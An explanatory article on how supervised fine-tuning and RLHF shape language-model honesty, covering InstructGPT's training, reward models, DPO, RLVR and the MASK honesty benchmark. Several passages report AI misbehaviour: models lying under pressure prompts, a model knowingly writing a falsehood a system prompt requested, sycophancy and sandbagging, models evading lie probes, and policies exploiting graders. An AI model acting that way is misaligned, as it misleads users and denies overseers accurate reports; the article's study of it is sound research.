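# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for honest and helpful language models

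## What honest and helpful mean for a language model

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for turning a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on a smaller, more selective dataset, often example answers written by people. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce the kind of answers those people preferred. OpenAI set the pattern for combining the two methods in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. Both methods act on what a model writes, but it is harder to determine how far they can make a model honest than how far they can improve its answers, partly because people use the word "honest" for several different properties.

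### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining minimises the loss

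$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the token that in fact came next.

No term in the formula depends on whether the passage is true. Suppose a web page repeats the myth that a person on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. A model that gives the myth high probability has a lower loss on that page than a model that expects a correction. On an astronomy site that corrects the myth, the second model has the lower loss. So it helps a model to learn both the fact and the myth, along with cues about which one a given text is likely to contain. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat plausible-sounding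 falsehoods, at first fell as models grew, because the larger models more often repeated misconceptions they had learned this way. Even larger models later reversed the trend.

The pretraining objective also leaves out usefulness. On the web, a question often appears in a list of other questions, so a base model may follow a user's question with more questions instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective "misaligned" because predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

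Post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining, changes the base model's weights further. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as above, but on example answers instead of web pages. RLHF replaces that loss with a score that reflects the judgements of labelers, the people developers pay to write or compare answers. In both methods, an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss or the score, and adjusts the weights accordingly. These adjustments can reach every layer of the network, but both methods are forms of output-level training because the loss and the score depend only on the model's output. Many different internal arrangements can produce the same output.

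### The three criteria

Developers needed a description of what a language model's output should be like. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic gave one that has lasted. They counted an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, does it concisely, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory text, refuses to aid dangerous acts and takes care with consequential advice. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is calibrated (it should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence) and is honest about its own capabilities, knowledge and, as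 far as possible, internal state. Askell and colleagues state that imitating the answers of a humble and honest expert would not be enough. A model can copy the expert's "I'm not certain" regardless of its own knowledge.

Askell and colleagues separated conflicts between the criteria that involve a single person, as when an honest answer hurts that person's feelings, from those between people, as when one user wants help building a bomb to use on others. They regarded the first kind as superficial, since honesty matters because people value it and can be treated as part of helping them and not harming them. For practical purposes, they still listed honesty as a separate criterion because they considered it important and distinct enough to deserve its own attention.

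They also expected honesty to be the easiest of the three to train without human input, since it is more objective than the others. That is plausible for accuracy and calibration, which a developer can check against an answer key, but much less plausible for the rest of their definition.

### One question, four models

Take the question "Can a person on the Moon see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye?" The correct answer is no. Truthfulness is the match between a model's answer and the facts. Honesty is the match between its answer and what the model itself represents as true. Since the two can come apart, there are four possible models:

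| Model | What it represents as true | What it answers | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The wall is not visible | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | The wall is visible | No | Yes | No |
| C | The wall is visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | The wall is not visible | Yes | No | No |

Model B seems odd but is easy to imagine. It learned the myth in pretraining, and then fine-tuning trained it to answer questions like this with "No, that's a common misconception." Model D learned the correct fact but answers "yes" anyway, perhaps because the user is writing a tourist brochure and clearly wants that answer.

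A labeler who sees only the answers and knows some astronomy can tell A and B from C and D. The labeler can't tell A from B, or C from D, because the models in each pair produce the same text and get the same mark. A labeler who believes the myth prefers the two models that answer wrongly.

When a model's belief is correct and the labeler is well informed, rewarding the true answer also rewards honesty. But when the model's belief is false, the same labeler penalises the honest model, C, and rewards the dishonest one, B. Training will push C towards answering "no". C may get there by correcting its belief, which makes it A, or by changing only its answer, which makes it B. The labeler rewards both outcomes equally. Better-informed labelers would therefore fix many errors in the "truthful" column without determining which outcome training produces.

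Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it cannot be measured from a single answer. A model that attaches "90% sure" to each of a hundred answers and gets sixty right is badly calibrated. Anyone with an answer key can detect this, but cannot tell from the key whether the model reports its confidence honestly. If the model internally represents each answer as 90% likely, it is honest but overconfident. If it represents each answer as 60% likely and writes 90% because labelers like confident answers, it is bluffing.

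### What a model "believes"

Defining honesty requires some account of what a model represents as true. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to determine a model's beliefs, so they measured InstructGPT's truthfulness instead. Whether "belief" is the right word for a language model remains in dispute. Ren and colleagues argue that it is close enough to be useful. They point to Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games that developed an internal representation of the board. They also cite evidence that a model that has encoded the Eiffel Tower's location uses that fact across many different prompts. Accepting their argument does not require supposing that a model believes things as a person does. Researchers commonly use two proxies for belief.

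One test of whether a model believes something is consistency. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, in settings where nothing favours a false answer, and add related questions whose answers should agree with the first. If model B says that the wall is invisible from the Moon and then includes it in a list of landmarks for lunar photographers, its "no" was not a stable belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass such checks more often, which at least suggests that there is something stable to measure.

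The consistency test only compares a model's outputs with and without pressure, so it cannot show that the answer given without pressure reflects what the model represents internally. If training had taught a model to give the same false answer to every wording of a question, the model would pass the test, and its false answers would count as honest mistakes.

The other stand-in looks inside. As a model processes text, each layer computes activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from them. To build one for truth, researchers run many statements with known truth values through the model, record the activation vector $h$ at some layer for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

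$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. (The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) They then test the probe on statements it has not seen. If it does well, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

The model may not use the information a probe finds. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, lists this as a basic limitation, along with the risk that a probe extracts something unrelated to the model's own computation. For instance, a probe might have learned how often people repeat a statement, which would match the truth for most statements but not for the one about the Great Wall. To test whether the information affects the answer, researchers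 have to intervene, for example by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Naseem also notes that probes for lying have reached reasonable accuracy but struggle when the deception is sophisticated or when training has taught the model to evade detection.

A probe also needs labels, which people supply. It is therefore easiest to check on questions where an answer key would have been enough to measure truthfulness. On those questions, the probe might also distinguish C from D, which no answer key can do.

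### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

For years, developers mostly tested "honesty" with questions that had right answers, and so measured knowledge. Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure honesty separately. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They also give the model a "pressure prompt", which a person has written to give it a reason to say something false, such as a press release to defend or a half-finished draft that already contains the falsehood. Another language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares these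 answers. MASK counts a lie when the model's statement under pressure differs from the belief shown in its other replies, and an inaccuracy when that belief differs from the facts.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The ten lie rates they list range from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, the amount of computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). In *The MASK Benchmark*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that they were confident honesty does not improve with scale, but were not confident that it gets worse. To check the whole procedure, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

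The headline *MASK* score is one minus the lie rate, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief count in its favour. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of examples, puts these cases at roughly 25–35% of responses. In the 2025 tests, no model stated its belief outright under pressure in more than 46% of examples, although the best lied in only about a quarter. A model that knew nothing and hedged every answer would get a perfect score. When a reader of *The MASK Benchmark* objected to the metric, the researchers replied that they had also computed a version without the "no belief" cases and thought both equally valid.

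Scores have since risen a great deal for some models. In October 2026, scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard ranged from about 42% to about 96%, with Mistral Medium 3 at 42.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 in reasoning mode at 95.3%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. An independent researcher who tested seven newer models for *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* found that most still fit the old pattern, in which more computing power makes models more accurate but not more honest, while two were far more honest than the pattern predicts. This wide spread among capable models suggests that developers' choices in post-training affect honesty scores more than scale does, and Ren and colleagues interpret their own data the same way. Some of the rise may be an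 artefact, because the people who wrote the pressure prompts tuned them against models from 2024.

MASK also covers only outright false statements, not deception by omission. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) pairs three of MASK's subtasks with a second benchmark that separately scores sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and strategic deception.

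The gains are not secure either. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported a lower MASK score for Mythos 5.1 than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Lack of knowledge does not explain the drop, because Mythos 5.1 scored higher on a separate test of factual knowledge than every Claude model except Mythos 5, and the gap between those two was within the margin of error. Anthropic traced the drop to cases where the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model, called for false claims, such as the claim that the Moon landing was faked. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model recognised that the claim was false, judged the request "low-harm", and wrote the falsehood anyway.

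That is model D, with an unusually clear record of what it represented as true, but it is less clear whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept, but they build the intent into their scenarios and do not test for it. A model that writes a hoax on request may be deceiving a reader or helping a client write fiction, and the text can be the same in both cases.

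## How InstructGPT was trained

OpenAI built InstructGPT's training method from existing techniques. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and trained a network to predict which clip a person would prefer. The network's predictions then served as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using the language model GPT-2, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) refined it for summaries of Reddit posts. Without using human judges, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei,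 Bosma and colleagues, 2021) rewrote more than 60 public datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a model called FLAN on them. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) did much the same with a smaller model, T0. Both models got better at kinds of tasks that were not in their training.

Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A short story or a polite email has no answer key, so the researchers screened candidates for agreement with their own judgements, hired about 40 as labelers, and trained the models on data the labelers produced.

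### Step 1: imitating example answers

OpenAI started with GPT-3, its base model at the time, in versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. Labelers wrote example answers to 12,725 training prompts. They had also written 11,295 of those prompts themselves, and customers had typed the rest into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Half of the example answers to the labelers' own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter.

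For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained the models on these answers with the pretraining loss for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first epoch, the models were already getting worse at predicting example answers outside the training set, which is the usual sign that a model has begun to memorise its data. Yet people preferred the answers of models trained for longer, so how well a model predicts a labeler's exact wording is evidently a poor measure of how good its answers are. Stiennon and colleagues had already given one reason, that the imitation loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

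The 16-epoch model served as a baseline. For the reinforcement learning in step 3, Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate model for only two epochs on the example answers, with some pretraining text mixed in. Accounts of the method often describe the two models as one.

In step 1, the model can learn honesty only from the answers labelers write. A careful labeler who knows the subject writes a true answer, and training makes the model more likely to give it too. But labelers write from their own knowledge and can't see what the model knows. Suppose a labeler looks up the population of a small town and writes it down. If the base model never learned that figure, training still pushes it to produce one, and it may learn the habit of stating precise numbers it doesn't know. Conversely, if a labeler writes "I don't know," training pushes the model to say the same, even though it may well have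 learned the answer.

### Step 2: learning to predict the labelers' choices

The team collected four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers, and models from step 1 wrote most of the answers. For each prompt, a labeler scored every answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for particular faults, and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. The team used only the rankings in the training that followed. Rankings are easier to use than scores because people apply a numerical scale inconsistently, as Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments.

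The team then trained a reward model to predict these rankings. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion weights for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable and would have needed far more computing power.

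To turn rewards into predictions, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The probability that a labeler prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

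$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of answers to the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler ranked higher in a given pair, and $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

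For a single pair, the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

| Reward of the preferred answer minus reward of the other | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose the reward model gives four answers the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeler ranked them in the same order. Three of the six pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3, so the average loss is $(3 \times 0.31 + 2 \times 0.13 + 0.05)/6$, or about 0.21. If the labeler had ranked the two middle answers in the opposite order, the gap for that pair would be −1 and its loss would rise from 0.31 to 1.31.

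When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch, since each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this. It also took less computation, because nine answers then need nine runs of the reward model instead of 36.

The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it. The team set the zero point by convention, so that the labelers' own example answers scored 0 on average. The comparisons only rank answers against each other, so they don't show whether any answer is good enough or true. If all nine answers repeat a myth, the labeler can still rank them, and the best-written version comes first.

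The gap between two answers' rewards measures how reliably people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 73% of labelers would choose one answer over another, the gap that minimises the loss is 1, whatever their reasons. If two answers differ only in that one contains a false claim, and one labeler in ten notices it while the other nine choose at random, the true answer is chosen 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.2. If the false answer also has a neater layout, and the nine who miss the error all choose it for that reason, the true answer is chosen 10% of the time and its reward ends up 2.2 lower than the false one's.

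OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data. For the final tests, the researchers reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". They explained that training a model to put truth or safety ahead of the user's request would have required deciding what it should refuse, and they left those decisions to later work. The published instructions that rank truth above helpfulness are therefore the ones OpenAI used to test InstructGPT, and the reward model learned from labels made under the earlier instructions.

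The labelers' knowledge matters as much. The researchers generally told them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, but a labeler who believes a myth has no reason to skip a question about it. To save money, the researchers collected only one labeler's judgement for most comparisons, so nobody else could catch the mistake. When several labelers ranked the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time.

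Labelers may also take shortcuts when choosing between outputs. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The model they trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The model's summaries were in fact more accurate. Of 30 Reddit summaries, 26 contained only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries. But the researchers had not wanted a model that copied. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labelers more closely. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more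 often than the researchers agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues kept those practices, including a chat room where labelers could ask about difficult cases.

### Step 3: training against the reward model

Step 3 used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and only the reward model scored the answers, with no labelers involved. The language model being trained is now called the policy, written $\pi$, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing what to do. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer.

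In each round of training, the policy wrote answers to a batch of 512 prompts, and the reward model scored each finished answer. Another network, the value function, estimated what score to expect. The algorithm raised the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer did better than expected and lowered it if the answer did worse. Over the whole run, the policy wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt.

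The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far one round can move the policy. With OpenAI's settings, once a token's probability has changed by 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further in that round does not improve the training objective. Reinforcement learning is necessary here because the reward applies to sampled text. Each sampled token is a discrete choice, so the training program cannot trace the reward back through it to the weights. The imitation loss involves no such choice and can be traced back directly.

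The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for the two-epoch model from step 1, which stays fixed. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The other two terms hold the policy back in different ways.

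The **KL penalty**, the term with $\beta$, is based on the ratio between the policy's probability of writing an answer and the fixed reference model's. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy becomes 1,000 times more likely than the reference model to give a certain answer, the logarithm is 6.9, and at OpenAI's setting of $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is about 0.14 units of reward.

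Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It encourages variety, because a policy that collapses onto one high-scoring answer has moved far from the reference. It also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since a reward model's scores can stop matching people's preferences when a policy is over-optimized for high scores. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep text coherent. In one controlled experiment, they replaced the human judges of cheerful writing with a classifier trained on product reviews, and noted that optimizing for its score without any constraint would lead to incoherent text.

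The penalty discourages any change to the policy's output probabilities, including improvements. If the reference model tends to repeat a myth, the penalty slightly reduces the net reward for correcting it. The penalty doesn't directly limit changes to the policy's internal workings, as long as the answers stay about as likely as before.

**The pretraining term.** The term with $\gamma$ is the pretraining objective from the previous section with its sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for predicting passages from GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the KL penalty did not fully restore performance and lowered the reward considerably. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote.

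The pretraining term brings web text, including the myths in it, back into the training signal. The researchers acknowledge that the term may make undesirable behaviour more likely when that behaviour appears in the pretraining data.

Step 3 included no fact-checking beyond what the reward model had learned to do from the rankings. The reward model had 6 billion weights and the largest policy had 175 billion, so the policy could have learned facts that the reward model had not. A true but obscure statement would then have been rewarded only for sounding like the statements that labelers prefer.

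OpenAI could repeat steps 2 and 3, with labelers ranking answers from the newest policy and a new reward model trained on those rankings. In practice, most of the comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO.

### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues stated it in 2019, and it makes clear what RLHF asks of a model. For one prompt, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and consider the quantity that training maximises:

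$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and dividing by whatever number makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

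Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The expression is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The ideal policy takes the answers the reference model could already give and changes how likely each one is. In this simplified example, the reference model has three possible answers to the question of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the rewards are invented.

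| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1 | 30% | 52% | 99.8% |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| "Yes" | 0 | 60% | 38% | 0.01% |

The reference model gave the right answer, "no", 30% of the time. The reward made "no" the usual answer without supplying any new fact. If the labelers had believed the myth, the rewards for "yes" and "no" would have been swapped, and the same formula would have made "yes" the usual answer.

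RLHF only reweights a model's possible answers, but the reweighting can be very strong. At OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Even the gap of 0.2 in the earlier example, where one labeler in ten noticed the false claim, would multiply the true answer's relative probability by about 22,000. The ideal policy therefore turns a slight majority preference among labelers into near-certainty, even when that preference comes from a shared blind spot. The formula still never rules out an answer completely, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero.

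Real training stops well short of the ideal policy. A policy can earn reward only for answers it writes, and InstructGPT's policies wrote 256,000 of them. When Ziegler and colleagues compared a trained policy with the ideal one, using a reward they could compute exactly, they still found a significant gap after 2 million samples, although longer training largely closed it. An answer that the reference model almost never gives may not come up often enough for the reward to reinforce it, so the choice of reference model matters more in practice than the formula implies.

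The formula specifies a probability for each answer but not how the network produces it. Models A and B from the previous section therefore satisfy the formula equally well, because both answer "no".

### How the recipe had changed by 2026

Developers have since replaced or supplemented most parts of this procedure. One change comes directly from the closed-form solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

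$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the loss in step 2 uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy. Write $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how much more likely the policy is than the reference to give an answer, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is then

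$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, no value function and no new answers generated during training. It trains on pairs of answers that labelers have already judged, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the reference. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a gap of 1 requires the odds of the preferred answer over the other to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The largest adjustments come from pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

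The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion weights. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO aims for the same ideal policy as PPO with the KL penalty, so a labeler's mistaken preference changes that ideal in the same way for both. But PPO trains on answers the policy writes as it changes, whereas DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of answers.

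*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes methods that replace or supplement human labelers with another language model, including one in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. AI feedback is attractive because it is cheaper, and a model can judge far more answers than 40 contractors can. However, any misconception it has learned can affect the rewards for all those answers.

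Written rubrics break the judgement into parts. *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, trains models that search for sources and write research reports. For each criterion in a rubric, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a language model award between 0 and 4 points, rescales the points to a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, and takes an average weighted by importance:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "answers the question" with weight 3 and "supports its claims with sources" with weight 2. A report that earns 4 points on the first and 2 on the second, which convert to 1 and 0.5, scores $(3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.8$. The scores for each criterion are easier to inspect than a single number from a reward model, and a developer can make accuracy its own criterion. The language model grading the report still has to recognise inaccuracies, and *PaperGym* (2026) warns that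 a policy can learn to exploit what such a judge misses.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgement with automatic checks where possible. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. By 2026, according to *PaperGym*, RLVR had become the dominant form of post-training for reasoning.

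If the answer key is right, labelers' misconceptions can't affect an RLVR reward. But RLVR works only for tasks that have an answer key, and a pass-or-fail reward checks only the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that adds rubrics to mathematics training because a pass-or-fail reward accepts a correct answer reached through spurious steps.

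Developers usually combine these methods. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a multilingual model trained in the same order as *Tülu 3*: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on around 200,000 pairs of answers, then RLVR on 10,000 prompts, most of them mathematics questions. The first step is almost the same as InstructGPT's. The second also uses comparisons between answers, as InstructGPT did, but without a separate reward model.

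All of these methods are output-level training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF, RLVR and rubric rewards alike as methods that reward a model for the responses it generates. DPO uses no explicit reward, but its loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to particular texts. The methods differ in who or what decides that a text is good, and so in how a false statement can slip through:

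| Method | Source of the training signal | How training can favour a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | The writer of the example is mistaken |
| RLHF with PPO | A reward model that predicts labelers' choices | Labelers prefer it, or the reward model wrongly predicts that they would |
| DPO | Labelers' choices between stored answers | Labelers prefer it |
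| AI feedback | Another language model's choices | The judging model prefers it |
| Rubric rewards | A score for each written criterion | No criterion covers it, or the judge misses it |
| RLVR | A program with an answer key or tests | It lies outside the part that the program checks |

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some rewards cover that reasoning too. This gives the grader more to examine, but the model also produces the reasoning, so training can shape it in the same way as the answer.

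## What InstructGPT achieved and what it could not measure

Labelers both supplied InstructGPT's training data and judged its answers. For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues had several models answer prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, then asked labelers which answers they preferred. In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, labelers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many weights.

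Plain GPT-3 is a weak comparison because it is only a base model, so the researchers also tested it with a prefix of worked examples to get it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and they used the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets, 78% and 79% of the time.

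Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT models as the default on the company's service for developers, describes the method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. That fits the ideal solution in the previous section, where RLHF reweights answers the model could already give. The effects of training also extended beyond the training data. About 96% of that data was in English, yet InstructGPT could write a French story about a time-travelling frog on request. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote one mostly in English.

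### Fewer inventions, and a cost

In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article, everything in the answer should come from the text the user supplied. Labelers marked 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's as containing information that was not in that text.

The results table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives slightly different figures, 41% for GPT-3 and 17% for InstructGPT. It also shows that the supervised baseline, which was trained only on example answers, invented content just 8% of the time. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 evidently didn't need reinforcement learning, and although labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers overall, it did worse than the baseline on this measure. Length may explain part of the gap, because many of the example answers were very short, and a short answer has less room for invented content. The comparison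 also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which started from a different model than the baseline.

Ouyang and colleagues had added the pretraining term to limit what they call an "alignment tax", the losses that PPO caused on standard tests. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. These are the scores of the 175-billion-weight models, out of 100:

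| Test | Worked examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with the pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and simple arithmetic) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
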